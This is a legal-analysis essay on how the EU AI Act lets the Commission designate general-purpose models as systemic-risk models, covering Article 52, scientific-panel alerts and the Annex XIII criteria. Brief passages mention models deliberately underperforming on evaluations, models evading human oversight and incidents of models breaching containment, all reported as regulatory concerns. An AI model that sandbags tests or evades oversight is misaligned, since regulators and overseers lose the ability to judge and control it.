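Article 52 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) lets the Commission designate a model itself in two cases. The first is when a provider fails to report a model that it should have reported. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model that presents systemic risks and "of which it has not been notified". The second is when the duty to notify doesn't cover a model. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate such a model on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models.

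Designation under Article 52(1) confirms the systemic-risk status a model already had, whereas designation under Article 52(4) gives the model that status. Most of the practical differences between the two follow from this, including when the extra duties begin.

### Models that a provider failed to notify

Under its Guidelines, the European Commission uses Article 52(1) to designate a model only when the provider has breached its duty to notify. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the high-impact capabilities condition, even if the Commission designates it much later. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 October 2026 and the Commission designates it on 1 March 2028. The provider should have been complying for seventeen months, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify and for any breach of Article 55 during that time.

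The duties apply automatically, so the Commission can enforce them without first designating the model. But a provider that never notified the Commission will probably deny that its model counts as a systemic-risk model, and a formal designation settles that question unless a court annuls it.

According to Mondaq, providers can be fined for intentional or negligent breaches, so a provider that made an honest mistake has a defence. If it carefully estimated its compute at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, its error was within the 30 percent that the Commission tolerates. The model would still be classified as having systemic risk, because designation does not depend on fault.

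A provider that fails to notify is unlikely to escape enforcement by waiting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct ends, and a failure to notify presumably continues until the provider notifies or the Commission designates the model. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The year without enforcement powers also doesn't help a provider that should have notified in 2025 and still has not. The Commission could already take decisions under Article 52 during that year, and the Guidelines provide for fines against providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026.

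It is less clear what the Commission has to prove. Above 10^25 FLOP, it can rely on the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(1) refers to a model "presenting systemic risks", so a provider could argue that the Commission must also prove the risks. The corresponding recital, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, refers only to whether the model "meets the requirements to classify" as a systemic-risk model. The recital's version is more sensible, because a provider that notifies has to show that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and it would be odd if a provider could shift that burden to the Commission by staying silent.

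The recital is also broader than the Guidelines. It covers a model whose provider failed to notify and one that had previously "not been known" to meet the requirements. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly by distillation from a larger one, and independent tests after its release show that it matches the leading models. If the footnote in the Guidelines is right that only compute or a major modification triggers the duty to notify, this developer has not breached any duty. The Commission could still rely on the wording of Article 52(1), but Article 52(4) would be a safer basis.

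### Models below the threshold

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that designation under Article 52(4) covers models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider has won a rebuttal. According to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission makes an overall assessment of factors such as the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy.

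The Commission can designate a model even if its provider has done nothing wrong. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and they are not retroactive. But the Guidelines provide no adjustment period after that date, and state-of-the-art adversarial testing takes time. In practice the provider should have some warning, because it has a right to comment before the Commission decides.

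The Commission often has to designate a model below the threshold before it can enforce Article 55, because providers outside the systemic-risk class have no duties under that article. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, and even to keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. If a small model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, the Commission would have to designate it first or find another breach, such as missing documentation.

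Which power the Commission uses therefore matters to the developer of the distilled model. Under Article 52(1), the developer would have had the extra duties since its model first matched the leading models, perhaps months before anyone ran the tests showing this. Under Article 52(4), it would start with no past breaches and could later ask for reassessment. A provider that had good reason to think its model was ordinary should expect the Commission to use Article 52(4), though the Act does not require this.

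Models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period that ends in August 2027. The Guidelines do not explain whether a designation shortens this period. The transitional rule refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without exception, which suggests that a designation does not shorten it.

### The three routes compared

| | Notification | Designation of an unnotified model | Designation on the Annex XIII criteria |
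|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Article 52(1) | Article 52(4) |
| Trigger | The model has high-impact capabilities or is going to have them, usually because its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP | The Commission learns of such a model and has received no notification | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models |
| Who decides | The provider first; the Commission rules on any rebuttal | The Commission | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert |
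| Who must prove what | The provider shows that the model meets the condition, and substantiates any rebuttal | The Commission shows that the model meets the condition, with the help of the presumption above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission shows equivalence under the criteria, with no presumption to help it |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the model met the condition, even if the decision comes years later | When the Commission informs the provider |
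| How the status can end | The Commission accepts a rebuttal | Article 52 has no procedure for this | The Commission reassesses the model, after six months at the earliest |

A provider can also go to court against a designation or a rejected rebuttal.

### How the Commission could find an unnotified model

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The documentation should usually reveal a model above the threshold, since the technical documentation that providers must keep includes the computational resources used for training, according to the *General FAQ*. But an open-source provider that wrongly believes its model is outside the systemic-risk class may rely on its exemption and have no documentation to hand over. The Commission would then have to ask for the compute figure as additional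 information.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under the implementing regulation, it can ask to use the model through a programming interface, or demand the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also inspect and change the model's internal state during a test, and its access may match or exceed that of the provider's employees. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers are doing.

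Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. To check their independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. It normally recruits these experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Evaluations are better for measuring a model's capabilities than for working out how much compute was used to train it. An evaluator can count the parameters from the weights, but can't tell from them how many tokens the developer trained the model on or how much synthetic data the developer discarded. The company's training records are therefore more useful when the Commission suspects that a model has crossed the compute threshold, but the Commission needs evaluations when a small model seems surprisingly capable.

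It can also get tips from outside. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the reporting channels that the AI Office opened this summer:

- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
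- The channel for downstream providers is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking Articles 53 to 55.
- The general complaints tool is open to everyone but does not cover the duties of model providers, and it requires complainants to identify themselves.

The whistleblower tool looks like the most promising way to find an unnotified model, because engineers know how many chips a training run used and for how long. A downstream company sees how well a model performs but rarely knows its training compute. The complaint channel for downstream companies also seems not to cover a failure to notify, which breaches Article 52. However, the Guidelines describe the right to complain as covering any infringement of the Act by a model provider, so the AI Office would have little reason to reject such a complaint.

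Outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute themselves. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a dense model with 120 billion parameters and mentions in a blog post that it trained the model on 18 trillion tokens. The short formula from the Guidelines gives:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Anyone can do this calculation, and the result is above the threshold even before post-training. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models, because an outsider has to guess the number of chips and the length of the run. If the estimate could be off by a factor of two, a figure of 5 × 10^25 still puts the model above the threshold, but with a figure of 1.2 × 10^25 the model could be above or below it. The AI Office can use even a rough estimate as a reason to ask the provider for the real figure. It can also draw on the JRC's expert reports on compute thresholds and on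 how to categorise models.

### The requests of August 2026

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, describes the safety and security questions that the Commission sent to some developers of the "most advanced" models in its first formal requests. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

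A second set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the US, Europe and Asia.

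The accounts differ on the date and legal force of the requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date must be wrong for at least some of them, because Euractiv and Borak both reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and warns that a provider can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine only after that. The title, "Simple request for information", would fit Euractiv's account. Mondaq explains that nobody has to answer a simple request under the rules for AI *systems*, but it mentions no such exception for models. A model provider would be unwise to count on one, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine in any case.

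None of the reported questions is about whether a provider has classified its models correctly, but Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk by now. Even a leaked list of recipients would not show which models are in the systemic-risk class. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months, so a provider that received no request may still have a systemic-risk model.

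### Asking for reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for reassessment under Article 52(5), starting six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The provider submits it through EU SEND.

If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can first request reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider must wait until 1 June 2028 to make another request. The Commission must take each request into account, but it can decline to reassess, and it has no deadline. If it declines, the second waiting period does not seem to apply, because Article 52(5) ties that period to a decision to maintain the designation after a reassessment. The provider could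 then presumably try again as soon as it had something new.

The clearest new reasons are changes in the world, such as the model losing most of its users or the leading models moving so far ahead that its capabilities are no longer equivalent to theirs. A benchmark result that the provider already had and forgot to submit is not new. A better test, developed after the designation, is a harder case if it shows that the model was never very capable, because the new evidence concerns something that was already true when the model was designated. The Guidelines call for an explanation of why the model "no longer" presents systemic risks, which suggests that the facts must have changed and that mistakes in the original decision would be left to the courts. But if the new test is good, the Commission would gain little from insisting on that reading, since it would be supervising a model that does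 not belong in the class.

New safeguards are probably not enough, since the Commission's reasons for refusing to count them in a rebuttal apply here too.

### What about a provider designated under Article 52(1)?

Article 52(5) applies only to designations "pursuant to paragraph 4". A provider that failed to notify, and whose model the Commission then designated under Article 52(1), has no right to request reassessment under that provision. It could point to the recital reproduced by Hannes Snellman, which refers to any provider "whose model has been designated" without mentioning a paragraph. This argument is weak because the sentence directly follows a description of the Annex XIII criteria, so it probably refers to designations under Article 52(4), and because a recital cannot extend an article whose wording is clear.

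A provider's best chance to present a rebuttal is before the Commission designates the model. Article 52(2) allows a provider to present a rebuttal "with its notification" and does not exclude late notifications. A company questioned about an unreported model could therefore notify at once and attach its arguments. It might still be fined for the delay, but its rebuttal would be on file. It is much less certain that a provider could do this after a designation, because the Commission could reply that it has already decided the matter.

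After that, the provider can ask the Commission to withdraw the decision, or challenge it in court. The Commission could also provide for a review in the designation, as it can when it rules on a rebuttal.

The lack of a reassessment procedure is easy to defend when a company has deliberately hidden a model, but it is harsher on a company that made an honest error in its estimate. Three years later, that company's model may be far behind the leaders, and the company would still have no formal way to request reassessment, while the provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) could request it every six months. Providers that notified the Commission but whose rebuttals failed are in much the same position, so the drafters seem to have limited reassessment to the one route that depends on a broad judgment under Annex XIII, rather than singling out providers that broke the rules.

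### Designations so far and the official list

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act. Neither its pages on general-purpose models nor its announcement on the start of enforcement mentions a designation. This does not prove that every provider has notified, because the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach in its Guidelines, and an official who discovers an unreported model will probably ask the provider to notify before preparing a formal decision.

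The Commission recently designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It did so under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, so the decision does not make the models behind ChatGPT systemic-risk models under the AI Act. They may well be in that class already for other reasons.

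The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its page on Article 52, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, links to the Guidelines but not to a list. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Act sets no deadline, so the Commission can argue that it is not late.

A complete list may be difficult to publish because providers have to notify before a large training run begins. Listing every notified model would reveal products that companies have not announced, and Article 52(6) protects their trade secrets. This is a poor reason to leave out models already on sale. Companies that build on those models need to know their status, because a firm that heavily modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the extra duties itself. Until the list appears, such a firm has to ask the original provider or estimate the compute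 on its own.

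## What does an alert from the scientific panel set in motion?

When the scientific panel issues a qualified alert about a model, the AI Office has to evaluate the alert within two weeks. The alert can lead to questions for the provider, an evaluation of the model or a designation, but it does not classify the model or require the AI Office or the Commission to act. The Commission can also designate a model without an alert.

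### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's rules, allows no more than 60. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of compute.

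Under the rules' national quotas, the panel should have between one and three experts from each EU member state, and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. This depends on suitable candidates applying and the panel still covering the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, blamed the member states for pressing the quotas on the Commission and doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. Zenner wanted people with direct experience of testing such models outside the companies that develop them.

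The Commission filled the quotas for all 27 member states. Eleven of the panel's 60 members come from outside the EU and the EEA, one fewer than the rules allow. They include Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Adam Gleave from Britain, who runs the research organisation FAR AI. The quotas evidently did not keep specialists out, though it is unclear from the names alone how many members could assess a frontier model themselves.

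During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule does not exclude former employees. It doesn't mention shareholdings either, but members must declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The secretariat publishes these declarations and the members' CVs.

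Members can still have strong views on regulation. El Cronista's *UN* identifies Moës as chief executive of The Future Society, a think tank. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other groups sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. A provider would probably bring up the letter if the panel issued an alert about its model. But Moës's role at the think tank isn't a tie to a provider, and one member cannot issue an alert alone.

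### From a suspicion to a vote

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model (a) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) meets the conditions for classification in Article 51.

The distilled model described earlier was below the compute threshold but matched the leading models in independent tests. A panel member who reads those results can start preparing an alert with colleagues without the AI Office's permission. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the chair can have the secretariat organise one, and the hearing's conclusions become public.

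The alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- a point of contact at the provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

A simple majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, must then vote for the alert. A majority of the votes cast is not enough, so if 40 members voted and 28 were in favour, the alert would fail.

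The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object in time. The panel probably could not use one for alerts, because Implementing Regulation 2025/454 requires a majority of members to decide, and treating silence as a vote in favour would weaken that safeguard for the provider.

### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel uses a secure interface to send an alert and, if needed, to correct or withdraw it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can request information, evaluate the model, or ask the provider to act, for example by reducing a risk. If it decides not to take any measures, it must close the alert.

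The two weeks start only when the AI Office receives a *complete* alert, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. Suppose the panel sends its alert on 1 March 2027, the AI Office asks for more test results on 10 March, and the panel supplies them on 24 March. The deadline moves from 15 March to 7 April. The regulation does not limit the number of these requests or set any consequence for missing the deadline.

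If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the body of member-state representatives. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert or to tell the Board, though the Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information. The panel has no right of appeal, but it could presumably send a new alert with better evidence. Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers, although *Recital 163* sounds more automatic when it refers to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

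The list of measures omits designation because it falls under Article 52. The omission probably has little effect, since an implementing regulation cannot take away a power that the Act gives the Commission. Article 52(4) expressly provides for designation following an alert, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) treats it as a possible result. In the case of the distilled model, the AI Office would probably begin with a request for information or an evaluation, and the Commission could designate the model months later. The two-week limit does not apply to that decision.

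### How the panel can get information from a provider

The panel can ask the Commission to question a provider, but cannot do so itself. The request needs the support of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). It must come from a rapporteur, who has to show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs.

The AI Office has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the request meets both tests, the Office may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the provider. The Office reports regularly to the Board on the requests and its decisions.

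Members can start an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission appoints the rapporteur, in consultation with the chair. Members working on an alert that the Commission did not ask for may therefore need the Commission's help before they can request documents.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. They must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. If the panel later votes on an alert, up to 57 other members must rely on what these three can tell them. Some may reasonably hesitate to vote for an alert when they have not seen the main evidence.

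### Why does Article 52(4) refer to the wrong kind of alert?

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on the Annex XIII criteria either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel under Article 90(1)(a), which concerns concrete risk. One would expect it to refer instead to Article 90(1)(b), which concerns classification.

The reference may be a mistake. Article 90 contains a similar slip where it requires the panel to give a contact for the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned", even though ground (a) covers any general-purpose AI model. It would also be strange if an alert could lead to designation only with evidence of a concrete danger, because designation itself does not depend on one.

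The case for the literal reading is stronger than this suggests. An alert on ground (b) may concern a model that its provider should have notified, which the Commission can deal with under Article 52(1). A model that still needs a designation under Article 52(4) can't, strictly speaking, already "meet" the conditions of Article 51, so the panel would have to rely on ground (a). On this view, the drafters deliberately gave each ground its own route.

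Recital 163 counts against that view. It describes ground (b) as covering a model that meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification, and this wording fits a model the Commission has not yet designated. The recital also treats the two grounds alike as reasons for an alert. A drafting mistake therefore seems the more likely explanation, but neither reading is certain.

On a third reading, the problem is mostly harmless, because the Commission can use the information in an alert on ground (b) to designate a model ex officio. Nothing in Article 52(4) suggests that it must ignore that information.

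The difference could still affect how the panel writes an alert. Good benchmark results for the distilled model would support ground (b), but they would not by themselves identify a concrete risk. If a test also showed that the model could break into hospital networks, it would be sensible for the panel to cite both grounds. If the panel had only the benchmark results, the Commission could avoid an unnecessary argument by describing any designation as ex officio. A provider might still raise the point in court, but it would have to explain why the Commission could not have made the same decision without an alert.

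### Can the panel see enough?

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the panel can often meet it with public evidence. Its members can read research papers, compare benchmark results and run their own tests on models whose weights are public. This evidence may be enough to support an alert about an open model that is unexpectedly capable.

They can learn less about closed models. They can test what the provider offers to customers, but they usually can't see how much compute went into training, which safeguards hide the model's full abilities, or what models the company uses internally. The open letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check their claims about compute and evaluation results. The panel can't do this checking by itself, because it gets confidential information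 only through the AI Office.

The AI Office has sources besides the panel. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the evaluation organisation METR, to help it recognise signs that models are evading human oversight. Whistleblowers also send tips to the AI Office. The office may well therefore know about a problem before the panel does. An alert is most useful when the evidence is public but scattered, or when officials have it but are reluctant to act.

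### How independent is the panel of the Commission?

In that last case, the panel's independence from the Commission matters as much as its independence from AI companies. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the JRC run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

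According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members of the scientific panel may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Most have jobs elsewhere, so they don't depend on the Commission for a living. The Commission also has no vote on whether the panel issues an alert.

The panel is therefore fairly free to warn the Commission but has little power to make it listen. The AI Office can close an alert without explanation, and panel members must keep confidential information to themselves even if they disagree with the decision. Requiring the AI Office to give its reasons to the panel and the Board would fix much of this without making alerts binding.

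### Alerts so far

There are no reports of a qualified alert. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission did not say whether panel members would see the answers.

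At that second regular meeting, on 23 November, the members were still working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that the chair had briefed the member states' representatives a few days earlier. Neither account mentions an alert, and neither does Mondaq's description of the August information requests.

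The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement doesn't mention alerts. More likely, the panel hasn't issued one because it is new and has had little reason to use the procedure. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, so an alert would have added little.

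## Which criteria decide a designation below the compute threshold?

To designate a model that is below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to find that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act as adopted, lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set;
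- (c) the training compute, or a substitute such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
- (d) the types of input and output;
- (e) benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The Act does not assign weights to the criteria, and only point (f) includes a number. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's edition calls for an "overall assessment", so a small model can still qualify. This gives the Commission a lot of discretion and makes its decisions hard for providers to predict.

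Article 51(1)(b) compares a model with the most advanced models, whereas the recital compares it with those "captured by the set threshold". When the legislators wrote this, few models had passed 10^25 FLOP, so the two groups were nearly the same. Many models have now passed it, and some are well behind the most advanced. The article takes precedence over the recital, so a designation would be legally safer if the Commission compared the model with the most advanced ones.

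### Parameters, data and compute

Points (a) to (c) describe what went into a model. They are fairly easy to check, because Annex XI requires a provider's technical documentation to cover the number of parameters, the origin and selection of the data, the number of data points, compute and energy consumption. Open-source providers may be exempt from that duty, but the Commission can still ask them for the figures.

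Parameter count has become a poor guide to capability because developers now make small models more capable. Annex XIII also does not specify whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

The size of a data set is just as easy to misread. A model learns very different things from a trillion tokens of text than from a trillion tokens of protein data, and the token count does not show how often the developer repeated the same material. Data quality matters more, but there is no unit for measuring it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that capability can depend greatly on data quality, which a compute figure does not capture. The Commission would probably learn most by finding out whether the data came from a stronger model, since that would explain how a small model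 became so capable.

Compute is an odd criterion for models below the threshold, since all of them used less than 10^25 FLOP. A low figure should not count heavily against designation, because the Commission has the power to designate so that it can reach models the threshold misses. Substitutes for compute, such as training cost and energy use, are even weaker criteria. Cost depends on chip prices and on whether the company includes failed experiments. Energy use may not be independent evidence, because Annex XI lets a provider that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from its compute. But an electricity bill could help the Commission if a provider's compute records were missing or implausible.

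The most detailed public work on measuring these criteria is a collection of six studies that the JRC released in October 2025. Fifteen outside experts worked on it between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can verify it. It recommends using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. It also notes that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models can now use more compute for reasoning when they answer a question. This is changing so fast that, according to the paper, its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

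The threshold would now have to be well above 10^25 FLOP to cover only 10 to 20 models. The Commission would then need to use the Annex XIII criteria more often, because the presumption would no longer cover capable models trained with moderate compute.

### Types of input and output

Officials can easily tell whether a model handles text, images or sound. It is harder to judge what this implies about risk, since a model that produces images as well as text is not necessarily more dangerous than one that produces only text.

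Point (d) also refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". This suggests comparing a video model with the best video models rather than with the best models of any kind. The Commission does not appear to have set any. Separate thresholds would also fit poorly with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced general-purpose models without dividing them by modality.

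The only specific type of input or output that point (d) mentions is biological sequences, such as the code of a gene or a protein. A model that works with them could help design a medicine or a pathogen.

### Benchmarks and evaluations

Point (e) should carry the most weight in most cases, because it concerns what the model can do. It covers how many tasks the model can perform without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The European Commission has singled out autonomy and tool use as potentially decisive.

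Which tools a model can use depends on the product built around it. A developer could release a model without a web browser or a programming environment, and a customer could add both in an afternoon. The Commission would therefore do better to test a model with ordinary tools attached than exactly as released.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to combine benchmark results into a single score. Their basket has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, which consist of difficult exam questions; the hardest level of MATH; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and parts of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test longer work on software and machine learning. Their worked example uses the first four benchmarks and results from more than 30 models. They set the weights with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the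 differences between models. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the hardest level of MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result (as a fraction of full marks) by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

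Suppose that a small model gets 75 percent on MMLU-Pro, 55 percent on GPQA-diamond, 70 percent on MATH-level-5 and 90 percent on HumanEval. Its score is:

1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.89

The model is well above GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but it might fall far short of a reference model from 2026. The formula can rank models, but the choice of reference model determines which of them count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk.

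To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also did well enough on GPQA-diamond and MATH would have to take the expensive programming tests. They describe these cut-offs as illustrative.

The highest possible score is 4.90, for a model with full marks, so the formula can no longer separate the best models as they approach that limit. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that models had reached this point on HumanEval and were close to it on MMLU-Pro. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months.

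An average hides uneven abilities, which is a more serious problem for designation. A model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score. The Commission would need separate tests for dangerous skills, which the proposal does not include because it is about general capability.

Providers could also make a model perform badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would take precedence.

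The collection also includes *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). Safety benchmarks have no obvious place in Annex XIII, because point (e) refers only to evaluations of capabilities. This is consistent with the Commission's refusal to count safeguards in a rebuttal.

### Business users and end-users

Under point (f), the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption does not establish that the model is equivalent to the leading ones, so reaching 10,000 users does not by itself lead to designation.

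The figure is also a poor measure of use, because it depends on availability. A model added to a large cloud platform's catalogue may be available to more than 10,000 European companies on the first day, even if hardly any of them try it. An open model that thousands of companies download and run on their own computers may have no *registered* business users.

Point (g), the number of registered end-users, sets no threshold or time period and doesn't restrict the count to users in the EU. Registered accounts accumulate over the years and include those of people who tried a product once. People also register for a product such as ChatGPT, not for the model behind it, and the company can replace that model without anyone signing up again.

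In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a better measure called reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but excludes someone who reads an article that a chatbot wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count.

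Röttger and colleagues propose that every company that gives people access to a model report each month how many users sent it more than a certain number of requests. Where users have no accounts, the company would count IP addresses. A company that offers the model through an API would count its customers, but one customer may be an app with a million users, so the app's operator would report too. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

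They reject easier sources such as downloads, search volume and news coverage, which measure a model's popularity but don't show how many people in the EU use it in a given month. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

Röttger and colleagues expect companies to start reporting once they have thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would affect a model's classification only at a much higher level, likely millions of users. The 10,000 business users in Annex XIII are hard to compare with that level, since one business can have one employee or a hundred thousand, but the Act's figure looks low.

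The main difficulty with the proposal is legal, because many of the reports would have to come from companies that only host someone else's model. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. It probably doesn't, at least as a standing monthly duty, because the Commission's power to request information is aimed at the model's provider. The Commission could therefore get good figures for models that people use mainly through the developer's own products, but much worse ones for open models hosted on dozens of platforms.

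### Can wide use alone justify a designation?

Suppose a chatbot runs on a model that is two years behind the leading models and has no unusual capabilities, but 30 million people in the EU use it every month. Could the Commission designate the model?

Several parts of the AI Act suggest that a model could be designated for its impact, even without high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities *or* an impact, and two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern users. Recital 111 treats a significant impact on the market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

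Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible. They say it would address harms that are small in any one conversation but add up over millions. For example, a chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias could shift what a society believes. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that these milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

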